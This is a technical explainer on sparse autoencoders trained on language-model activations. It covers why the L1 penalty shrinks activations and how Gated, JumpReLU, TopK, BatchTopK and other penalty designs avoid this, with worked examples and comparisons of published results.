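In the control (first row), extra training alone achieved almost nothing. Scale factors account for about two thirds of the best result. They can't change which latents fire or what direction each one adds, so any description of when a latent fires stays valid. Training the decoder changed the directions only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new.

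Fine-tuning the decoder also raised the norm ratio in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98, which removed 45% to 80% of each layer's shortfall. The rest may come from missing features. Even after the best repair, the SAEs had about 91% of their original squared error and 76% of their original perplexity gap, so weak activations contributed to both but were not the main cause of either.

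The pattern of corrections only partly matched the theory. If the penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent, weak latents should need larger scale factors than strong ones, and they did. But under the one-feature model, frequency should make no difference, and in the fifth layer the latents that fired more often needed larger corrections (a correlation of 0.79 between the scale factor and the logarithm of frequency). This link remained after controlling for strength.

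Fine-tuning the encoder failed because L0 rose drastically whenever the encoder's parameters could change, even if only its biases and the scale factors were free. Without the sparsity penalty, switching on another latent can reduce the error with no penalty for doing so. In a ReLU encoder, raising a bias to restore lost strength also brings back the false signals that the cut-off had removed.

### What rescaling can't repair

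The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a latent, so multiplying by a scale factor can correct the latent at only one strength. If a latent loses 0.2 and usually fires at 1.8 instead of 2, a factor of 1.11 corrects its usual strength. But the same factor raises 0.4 to only 0.44 when the true strength is 0.6, and raises 3.8 to 4.2 when the true strength is 4. Adding a constant to each latent that fires would solve this, at least when the latents' directions are at right angles.

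Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of L1 SAEs trained on the neurons of a one-layer language model, then learned both a scale factor and a shift for each latent to correct the shrinkage. This removed the shrinkage but only slightly improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. Gated SAEs with the same number of latents still had a much better trade-off.

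The repaired SAE can compute everything a Gated SAE can, but its directions still come from training with the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that most of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from better directions. This is a strong objection to treating rescaling as a full repair, since rescaling, like refitting, can't split a merged latent.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) suggests something similar as one of two possible explanations for why ReLU and TopK SAEs differed on SAEBench. Shrinkage may lead ReLU SAEs to learn different and less faithful features, so they would have more to gain from fine-tuning on the KL divergence. The other possible explanation is that ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately, which doesn't require their features to be worse.

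Another experiment by Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggests that the dictionary is often less damaged than the encoder. They discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose the latents and activations for each input. With this search, the best L1 dictionary was almost as good as the best Gated one. It came from an SAE trained with a light penalty and an L0 of about 100. Dictionaries trained at that L0 often worked better than sparser ones, even when the search could use only about ten latents.

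This suggests training with a light penalty and imposing more sparsity afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes works with the ordinary encoder too. When they kept only the strongest latents of a ReLU SAE trained with a low penalty, it could reconstruct better than one trained with a higher penalty to a similar L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that many latents in L1 SAEs fire very weakly, so an L0 of 100 may overstate how many latents matter to the reconstruction.

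## How do gated and JumpReLU autoencoders avoid shrinkage?

The encoder of a ReLU SAE computes one number for each latent. The latent is active if that number is above zero, and the number's size sets how strongly it fires. A sparsity penalty only needs to limit how many latents are active, but the L1 penalty also reduces how strongly they fire. Google DeepMind introduced two designs in 2024 that separate whether a latent is active from how strongly it fires: the Gated SAE in April and the JumpReLU SAE in July.

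### A cut-off that subtracts nothing

Suppose an input contains one feature, with strength 2. The SAE has a latent for it, and also a second latent whose direction has an inner product of 0.15 with the first. If the encoder projects the input onto each direction, it reads 2.0 for the first latent and 0.3 for the second, whose feature is absent. A JumpReLU sets every reading up to a threshold θ to zero and passes larger readings on unchanged, so it treats these two readings differently from a ReLU:

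| Encoder | First latent | Second latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold to remove false activations also lowers the true ones.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example with noisy readings. The readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with its cut-off at 0 fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. With the cut-off at 1, it fires on only 16% of them and misses 2% of the inputs that have the feature. But it outputs only the amount by which a reading exceeds 1, and this amount must be doubled to bring the average for inputs with the feature back to about 2. A reading of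 1.5 becomes 1, and a reading of 2.5 becomes 3. A JumpReLU with θ = 1 leaves both readings unchanged.

A threshold doesn't prevent mistakes about which features are present. With θ = 0.5, it removes a real feature of strength 0.4 and passes interference of 0.6 at full strength. The ReLU in the table would have cut that interference to 0.1.

### The Gated SAE

A Gated SAE computes two readings for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and one to estimate its strength:

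u = G(x − c) + b

m = ReLU(M(x − c) + b′)

zᵢ = mᵢ if uᵢ is above zero, and 0 otherwise

The first line is the gate path and the second is the magnitude path. The decoder is the same as in a ReLU SAE. Two separate encoder matrices would increase the SAE's parameters by about 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues make each row of M a multiple of the same row of G:

row i of M = exp(rᵢ) × (row i of G)

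The exponential keeps the multiple positive, so both paths use the same direction for each latent, but each path has its own scale and bias. The SAE has only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU SAE.

Gradient descent cannot train the gate's bias if the loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of open gates. The number of open gates, like L0, has zero gradient almost everywhere, and a small change in u almost never affects the reconstruction either. With shared rows, the directions could still be learned through the magnitude path.

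Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂) + …) + ‖x − x̂ᵍ‖²

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate readings, which do have a slope. This penalty alone would close every gate, so the third term requires the gate readings to be useful as activations too. It uses a second reconstruction, x̂ᵍ, which the decoder makes from ReLU(u) instead of z.

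The gate readings do shrink, but this does little harm because the SAE uses only their sign. The second and third terms together are an ordinary L1 loss, so with λ = 0.4, u settles at 1.8 for a feature of strength 2. Since u is positive, the gate opens. The scale and bias of the magnitude path depend only on the first term, and they can bring m to the full 2.0. For a feature of strength 0.15, the gate stays closed.

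The third term treats the decoder as frozen, so its gradient changes the gate but not D or c. Otherwise the dictionary would also adapt to the shrunken readings. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder in a one-layer language model, the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered got worse.

The L1 penalty still affects the rows that the two paths share. It is also still lower with one open gate than with two when features always occur together, so the Gated SAE removes the shrinkage but not the incentive to merge features.

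### Evidence for the Gated SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models they tested attention outputs, the residual stream and the outputs of the MLPs, which are the blocks of neurons in each layer. At many of these sites, a Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. These pairs from their results have nearly equal loss recovered:

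| Site | L0, L1 SAE | L0, Gated | Loss recovered, L1 SAE | Loss recovered, Gated | γ, L1 SAE | γ, Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, residual stream | 27.8 | 12.3 | 97% | 97% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, MLP output | 56.8 | 24.4 | 87% | 88% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, attention output | 25.1 | 10.1 | 83% | 84% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP output | 79.8 | 38.3 | 78% | 78% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

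The L1 SAEs in the table had 196,608 latents and the Gated SAEs had 131,072, to match training compute. With the same number of latents, a Gated SAE needs 50% more compute than an L1 SAE because it runs the decoder twice during training. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of it is spent producing activations or reading them from disk.

These Gated SAEs show no overall shrinkage, since their γ is at or very near 1. The design doesn't guarantee this. One Gated SAE in layer 6 of Gemma-7B, trained with a light penalty, had a γ of 2.56 and still recovered 99.6% of the loss.

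The L0 comparison probably overstates the Gated SAE's advantage somewhat, because weakly firing latents inflate the L0 of L1 SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these latents after training, which can be done with little compute, might close part of the gap.

In tests on the one-layer model, removing the scale factors r, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, made the results slightly worse. So did giving each path its own encoder matrix, even though this added many parameters.

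A gated encoder might pick out things that the language model can't, because the model contains no step functions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on held-out data, but did not test whether the latents correspond to variables the model uses.

In a small blinded study, raters judged whether 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B were interpretable. They looked at examples of text on which each latent fired, then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than baseline latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave p = 0.06, so the study doesn't show that Gated latents are easier to interpret. The difference came mostly from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream.

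The conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.), reports that all the raters were authors or colleagues experienced in interpreting latents. The raters also focused on each latent's strongest activations. Interference mostly produces weak activations, so the study was a poor test of whether the gate removes false signals.

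### From gates to thresholds

With shared rows, a trained Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with a JumpReLU encoder. Write gᵢ for row i of G. The gate opens when

gᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ > 0

Multiplying by exp(rᵢ) and then adding b′ᵢ − exp(rᵢ)bᵢ to both sides gives

exp(rᵢ)gᵢ·(x − c) + b′ᵢ > b′ᵢ − exp(rᵢ)bᵢ

The left side is now the magnitude path's value before its ReLU. The latent outputs this value if it exceeds θᵢ = b′ᵢ − exp(rᵢ)bᵢ, and zero otherwise. If θᵢ is negative, the encoder acts as a plain ReLU. In the example with λ = 0.4, the gate's bias is −0.2, the magnitude bias is 0 and the scale is 1, so θ is 0.2.

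Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the gate and trained the thresholds directly. Their JumpReLU SAE has a single encoder with one learned threshold per latent, and its loss penalises the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

For a single feature of strength g, the loss is λ (the sparsity penalty) if the latent fires at exactly g, and g² (the reconstruction error) if it stays off. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent fires at g if g is above √λ, and stays off otherwise. With λ = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5, and every feature above it keeps its full strength.

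This loss still favors merging. When two features always fire together, using one latent instead of two halves the penalty from 2λ to λ, whereas merging reduced it by about 29% in the earlier L1 example.

### A gradient for the threshold

For any one input, a tiny change in θ almost never matters. A reading of 0.7 passes whether θ is 0.50 or 0.51, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero. But raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 does switch the latent off on inputs whose readings lie between the two values. Over a large dataset there will be some of these, so the *average* loss changes smoothly with θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that its slope is

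slope = (R − λ) × p(θ)

Here R is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off on inputs where its reading is exactly θ, and p(θ) is the density of readings at θ, which measures how common such inputs are. If R is less than λ, keeping the latent on at the threshold adds more to the sparsity penalty than it removes from the squared error, so gradient descent raises θ. In the one-feature case R is θ², so θ settles at √λ, which matches the calculation above.

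A batch of training data will contain few or no readings exactly equal to θ, so the method uses every reading within a narrow window around θ. The window's width, ε, is called the bandwidth, and the function that weights the readings inside it is called the kernel. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangular kernel, which weights them equally. For a batch of N inputs, the estimated slope is the sum of (rise in error − λ) over the inputs whose readings fall in the window, divided by Nε.

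For example, let θ be 0.45, λ be 0.25 and ε be 0.001, and suppose that 4 of the 4,096 inputs in a batch have readings between 0.4495 and 0.4505. Switching the latent off raises the error by about 0.20 on each. The estimated slope is 4/(4,096 × 0.001) × (0.20 − 0.25), or about −0.05, so training raises θ.

In practice, the training software gets this estimate from a straight-through estimator, which uses the true jump to compute the SAE's output and loss but an artificial slope to compute the gradient. At the threshold, the latent's output jumps by θ and the count of active latents jumps by 1. Spreading these jumps over a window of width ε gives slopes of −θ/ε and −1/ε with respect to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that this estimator gives exactly the window estimate of the true slope, although straight-through estimators are often only a convenient trick.

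A small ε makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall in the window, while a large ε biases it by including inputs whose readings are far from θ. The researchers chose 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to have an average squared length of one. Other kernels, such as triangular and Gaussian ones, worked about as well.

In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty on the number of active latents changes only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder directions are trained on the squared error alone, so nothing in the loss shrinks the activations that pass the threshold. A JumpReLU SAE also takes less compute to train than a Gated SAE because it doesn't need a second reconstruction.

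### Comparisons with Gated and TopK SAEs

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs. They trained all three on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers, with 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens of text. They mainly measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose when they spliced in an SAE's reconstructions. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the loss less than Gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. The researchers call the design a mild improvement. Their full comparison covers only one model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave similar results.

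These curves are only indirect evidence about shrinkage. O'Neill and colleagues measured it more directly in JumpReLU SAEs and found a γ close to 1 on two Gemma 2 models.

Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three designs similarly interpretable. Scores from a language model for 1,000 latents per SAE also differed little between designs compared with the variation within each design.

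### Later training recipes

Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for its first large public collection of SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind (2024) counted more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents for the two smaller models alone, though many of the latents probably overlap.

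Other researchers found the design hard to train. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post by a researcher who had tried the original method, reports that L0 hardly fell during the first billion tokens and that changing λ seemed to have no effect until then. Training took about 2 billion tokens, and the researcher never got the method to work on toy models.

Anthropic's interpretability team published a different recipe in January 2025. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, kept the JumpReLU but let the straight-through gradient reach all the SAE's parameters, including the encoder's. They also replaced the count of active latents with a smooth penalty:

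λ(tanh(4z₁‖d₁‖) + tanh(4z₂‖d₂‖) + …)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a weak activation adds to the penalty in proportion to its strength, while any strong one adds about 1. In principle this could shrink weak activations. But at the team's suggested λ of 20, a single feature is worth keeping only if its strength is above about √20, or 4.5. At that strength tanh is almost perfectly flat, so the penalty behaves like a count and causes practically no shrinkage. (The team scales activation vectors to an average length of √n for n dimensions, so 4.5 is a small part of a typical vector.)

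Conerly and colleagues' recipe also increases λ from zero over the whole of training, whereas in the original method it reached full strength after 10,000 steps. They start with about 10,000 latents firing on each input and add a very small penalty for latents that don't fire, which they found extremely helpful against dead latents. Their bandwidth of 2 equals about 0.03 on Google DeepMind's scale for vectors with 4,096 entries, which makes the window about thirty times as wide as the original. A wider window gives each threshold more inputs to learn from. This may be one reason the recipe trains faster, but the team did not test most of its choices separately.

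In the 2025 post, L0 responded to λ immediately with this recipe, and training needed far fewer tokens. The recipe also worked on toy models, where L0 tended to settle near the true number of active features, though less reliably than with an L1 penalty. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs also did better at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, in a test of predicting labels for a text from 16 latents.

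Google DeepMind (2025) released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the training, which keeps the original bandwidth of 0.001 but replaces the sparsity penalty with

(2λ/L*) × (number of active latents − L*)²

where L* is the desired L0. The original penalty always favours fewer active latents, so researchers had to find the right λ by trial and error. This one is lowest at the target and raises L0 if it falls too far.

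The recipe also uses a form of Matryoshka training, which helps keep specific latents from taking over part of a general latent's role, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether SAEs combine independent features to improve sparsity, as they do in toy models.

### Latents that fire too often

In the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. One plausible reason is that the L1 penalty in Gated SAEs grows with a latent's strength, so it heavily penalizes a latent that fires strongly on much of the text. The JumpReLU penalty is the same for each token a latent fires on, however strongly it fires. The pattern is less clear at a 1% cut-off, where Gated SAEs had about as many latents above it as JumpReLU SAEs, and sometimes considerably more.

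The frequent latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,072 latents. They make up a larger share of the active latents. Seventy latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens account for at least 7 of the active latents on an average token, and every SAE in this comparison had an L0 below 100.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found these latents harder to interpret than others, although they were easier to interpret in sparser SAEs. If they make up 0.06% of the dictionary, a random sample of 1,000 latents contains fewer than one of them on average, so the interpretability comparisons between JumpReLU and Gated SAEs provide very little evidence about them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later argued that the usual average interpretability score is misleading for this reason, and tried weighting each latent's score by how often it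 fires.

JumpReLU training can penalise frequent firing directly. A latent's frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active, so the straight-through estimator can supply a gradient for frequency too. McDougall and colleagues added such a penalty in Gemma Scope 2, and a strong version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Penalizing high-frequency latents may not make an SAE more faithful. A commenter on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that some frequent latents might represent something the model uses on much of its input. Splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.

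*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, supports this objection. Most of the frequent latents it examines come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. An SAE would need such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because its activations can't go below zero. When the researchers trained SAEs from different random starting points, the individual latents changed but the subspace they spanned stayed much the same. This suggests that the subspace is a real part of the model's activations, but that the directions the SAEs learn within it are arbitrary. Such latents could be hard to interpret individually even if the signal they jointly represent matters to the model.

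## How do TopK, BatchTopK and other penalties avoid it?

TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by having no sparsity penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The encoder instead limits each input to a fixed number of active latents. BatchTopK SAEs apply this limit across a whole batch rather than to each input. Other designs keep a penalty but change its shape so that it hardly affects strong activations.

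### Keeping the k largest

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought TopK to language models in June 2024, building on a 2013 design called the k-sparse autoencoder. Its encoder and loss are

z = TopK(E(x − c))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK leaves the k largest readings unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the same as in a ReLU SAE.

Suppose that k is 2 and that an input contains two features at right angles, with strengths 2.0 and 0.9. Of the SAE's five latents, the first two match these features and the other three pick up only interference:

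| Encoder | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an L1 penalty, lowering the first latent from 2.0 to 1.9 reduces the penalty by more than it raises the error. In a TopK SAE, the same change raises the error by 0.01 with no offsetting reduction, because TopK fixes the number of active latents at two and doesn't penalize their strength. The loss is (z₁ − 2)² + (z₂ − 0.9)², which is lowest at the true strengths of 2.0 and 0.9.

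*AbsTopK* (2025) derives the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders from one rule, which chooses activations that stay close to the readings while keeping a sparsity penalty low. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, the rule subtracts a constant from every reading, as a ReLU with a negative bias does. If the penalty is the number of active latents, the rule either leaves each reading unchanged or sets it to zero, which gives JumpReLU and TopK. In the example, a JumpReLU with any threshold from 0.3 up to just below 0.9 would give the same output as TopK.

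TopK removes the downward bias, but individual activations can still be wrong, as the refitting tests showed. One reason is that a single-layer encoder can't get every activation right, even with a perfect dictionary. For a latent's activation to match the strength of its feature whatever else is present, its row of E must be at right angles to every other feature's direction. The latents can't all meet this condition if there are more features than dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a single-layer encoder must fall short of the best possible activations when two or more features can be active together. They also found that encoders with extra layers could give more interpretable latents on GPT-2.

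The incentive to merge features also remains. If two features always fire together, using a single latent for both frees one of the k places for another latent.

### Dead latents and how to revive them

A latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't learn to rank higher. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it. Other designs have the same problem. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in one Anthropic SAE were alive.

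Gao and colleagues used two remedies. They started each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Training flags a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. For each input, AuxK takes the error of the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and reconstructs *that* from the dead latents with the largest readings, usually 512 of them. If ê is this second reconstruction, the full loss is

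loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

The AuxK term gives dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the active latents missed. Once a dead latent's value is among the k largest on some input, it contributes to the main reconstruction again. AuxK adds about 10% to the compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE.

Dead-latent rates from different papers may not be comparable, because the definition of "dead" varies. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a TopK latent as dead after 256,000 examples without firing. A latent that fires about once in a million tokens would usually count as dead under that definition but not under Gao and colleagues'.

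### TopK against ReLU

On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents had a better trade-off between L0 and squared error than ReLU SAEs of the same size, and about the same trade-off as Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, the advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Dead latents don't explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had no more of them than the TopK SAEs did.

TopK also seems to produce fewer false activations. Gao and colleagues described latents by the token patterns that activate them, then used the descriptions to predict activations on other text. Recall, the share of actual activations that the descriptions predicted, was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0, and precision was only slightly lower. These results are consistent with TopK removing weak activations that don't fit a latent's main pattern.

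In the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a lower error again didn't mean a better dictionary. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 9 had an average squared error of 0.0006, compared with 0.0033 for an L1 SAE with an L0 of 10.7. Yet each dictionary contained a close match for only 23% of the features the toy model stored.

A latent that closely matches a feature may still never fire for it. In the SAE with k = 4 that the paper examined, two of the 22 stored features had a matching latent that didn't fire when the feature appeared alone. Each of these features pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one direction for the pair. Because activations can't be negative, the latent fired for only one of the two. *AbsTopK* proposes keeping the k readings with the largest *absolute* values, so that one latent can represent both features.

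### What a fixed count costs

A TopK SAE uses k latents on every token, regardless of how many features the token contains. Suppose k is 2. A simple input contains a single feature of strength 2.0, and its next largest reading is 0.3, from interference. A complex input contains three features at right angles to each other, with strengths 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9.

| Input | Kept by TopK | Squared error | Kept by BatchTopK | Squared error |
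|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.0, 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Complex | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.81 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0 |

TopK keeps exactly two latents for every input, so it passes a false signal at full strength on the simple input and drops a real feature three times as strong as that signal on the complex one. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings across both inputs, which avoids both mistakes while still using two latents per input on average.

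*Priors in Time* (2025) relates TopK and BatchTopK to a penalty on the number of active latents. TopK is equivalent to giving each input its own penalty coefficient, set so that exactly k latents fire. BatchTopK is equivalent to using one coefficient for the whole batch, so the amount by which a latent must reduce the error to be kept is about the same for every input.

TopK SAEs also overfit to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues increased k after training, the error kept falling until k was slightly above its original value, then rose substantially. Adding an eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k during training solved this problem but made the SAE slightly worse at k itself.

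### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained the autoencoders in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* on batches of 4,096 tokens. With k = 32 and 12,288 latents, the encoder keeps the 131,072 largest of about 50 million activations in each batch. The loss is again the squared error plus AuxK, so nothing shrinks the activations it keeps.

This rule is awkward to use after training, because whether a latent fires on one token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation that the rule keeps in each of many batches and use the average of these values as a fixed threshold. The trained SAE then works as a JumpReLU SAE, except that all its latents share one threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure.

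With a fixed threshold, L0 is no longer exactly k, but it stays close. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports average L0 values between 63.0 and 65.2 for BatchTopK SAEs with a target of 64 on eight language models. By contrast, Bussmann and colleagues had to find a separate λ for each L0 when they trained JumpReLU SAEs for comparison. To get L0 values near 16, 32 and 64, they used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

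In experiments with BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly the marker at the start of a text, where the activation vector contains little information.

At a given L0, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and raised the spliced model's loss less. BatchTopK also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at every L0 tested, but raised the model's loss less only at the lowest L0, 16. The JumpReLU SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what Google DeepMind used in its own JumpReLU comparison. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability.

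When all the latents compete across a batch, a few with very large activations can take most of the places and crowd out weaker but more informative ones. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues call this an "activation lottery" in *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*. Favoring large activations is often right for reducing squared error, since a strong activation usually accounts for more of the vector, but it is wrong if the model relies on a feature that is always weak. JumpReLU training can give such a feature its own lower threshold.

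### Changing the shape of the penalty

Designs that keep a penalty can still avoid most of the shrinkage if the penalty rises slowly at high activations. Suppose the loss for one feature of strength g is (a − g)² + λP(a), where P is any smooth penalty. If the latent stays active, the loss is lowest at

a = g − (λ/2) × (slope of P at a)

The slope of P is therefore the pull on the activation, relative to L1:

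| Penalty P(a) | Slope at a = 0.25 | Slope at a = 1 | Slope at a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √a | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| a^0.2 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| tanh(a) | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.001 |

With λ = 0.4, L1 lowers an activation near 4 by 0.2. The penalty a^0.2 lowers it by about 0.013, and tanh by less than 0.001.

**p-annealing** moves gradually down the first three rows of the table during training. Karvonen and colleagues introduced it in their work on chess and Othello models. They penalise the sum of aᵖ, keeping p at 1 for the first 10,000 training steps and then lowering it steadily to 0.2. As p approaches 0, aᵖ approaches 1 for every active latent, so the penalty approaches a count of the active latents.

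Starting with a low p works poorly because the slope of aᵖ grows without limit as a approaches zero, so the penalty very strongly pushes latents that fire weakly early in training back to zero. In early experiments, Karvonen and colleagues found that low values of p made training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

They also adjust λ as p changes to keep the total penalty about the same, which alters the pull on each latent. Suppose two active latents have strengths 4 and 0.25. Lowering p from 1 to 0.2 roughly halves the sum of aᵖ, from 4.25 to 2.08, so λ has to roughly double. The pull on the strong latent falls to 14% of its value under L1, but the pull on the weak one rises by 24%, so weak activations can still shrink.

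P-annealing reduced reconstruction bias about as much as the Gated design on both games. It also matched Gated SAEs on how well single latents identified facts about the board, such as a knight on a particular square. Gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the model's loss, but they need more compute. Because p-annealing changes only the penalty, Karvonen and colleagues could also combine it with the Gated design.

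**The tanh penalty** levels off completely. Adam Jermyn and other members of Anthropic's interpretability team described it in February 2024, in an earlier set of research notes from Conerly and colleagues. Their penalty on each activation was

(A/B) tanh(Ba)

The penalty's slope is A at a = 0, the same as that of an L1 penalty with coefficient A, and is close to zero once a is several times 1/B.

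These SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than L1 SAEs, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Changing A and B over a wide range didn't help.

The frequent latents may arise because the tanh penalty pulls only weakly on strong activations, as may also happen in JumpReLU SAEs. The team considered a simple version of this idea, in which only the total pull towards lower activations matters, but then a large enough tanh penalty should have removed the frequent latents, and it didn't. The team put the method aside, but Conerly and colleagues used a tanh penalty again in their JumpReLU recipe in January 2025.

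### ProLU

In a ReLU encoder, a bias that removes false signals also lowers the true ones, and changing the penalty doesn't fix this. Glen Taggart's *ProLU*, from April 2024, changes the encoder and keeps the L1 penalty. For a reading m and a bias b, a ProLU outputs m if both m and m + b are above zero, and 0 otherwise. When b is negative, this is the same function as a JumpReLU with a threshold of −b.

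As with JumpReLU, the true gradient for b is zero almost everywhere, so Taggart substitutes an artificial one. The version that worked better also multiplies the gradient for m by 1 + m when the latent is active. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change where the gradient reaches zero. In the one-feature case, the L1 penalty therefore still shrinks a latent with constant strength g to g − λ/2.

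ProLU SAEs nevertheless had a better trade-off between L0 and the spliced model's loss than ReLU SAEs with either an L1 or a square-root penalty. Taggart was unsure why. When he compared the SAEs on squared error and the L1 norm, the two quantities training was meant to minimise, plain ReLU SAEs were among the best throughout. The improvement might therefore come from artificial gradients that happen to lower L0 rather than from more consistent activations. ProLU SAEs also seemed to have less shrinkage at a given L0, perhaps because the threshold removes false signals, so a smaller λ is enough.

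The same version was difficult to control. When Gao and colleagues trained it, L0 stayed below 25 even with a very small penalty.

### Design or training recipe?

Differences between published SAEs often come from how researchers trained them rather than from the activation function. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that individual TopK latents did more damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU latents in a comparison across different models. But when the paper compared SAEs with the same number of latents on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU latents did slightly more damage (p = 0.036).

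Two JumpReLU recipes differed much more clearly on that layer. The median damage, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for a community-trained SAE. This is probably because Gemma Scope fixes the length of its decoder directions at one and the community SAE doesn't, so each of the community SAE's latents can change the activation vector more.

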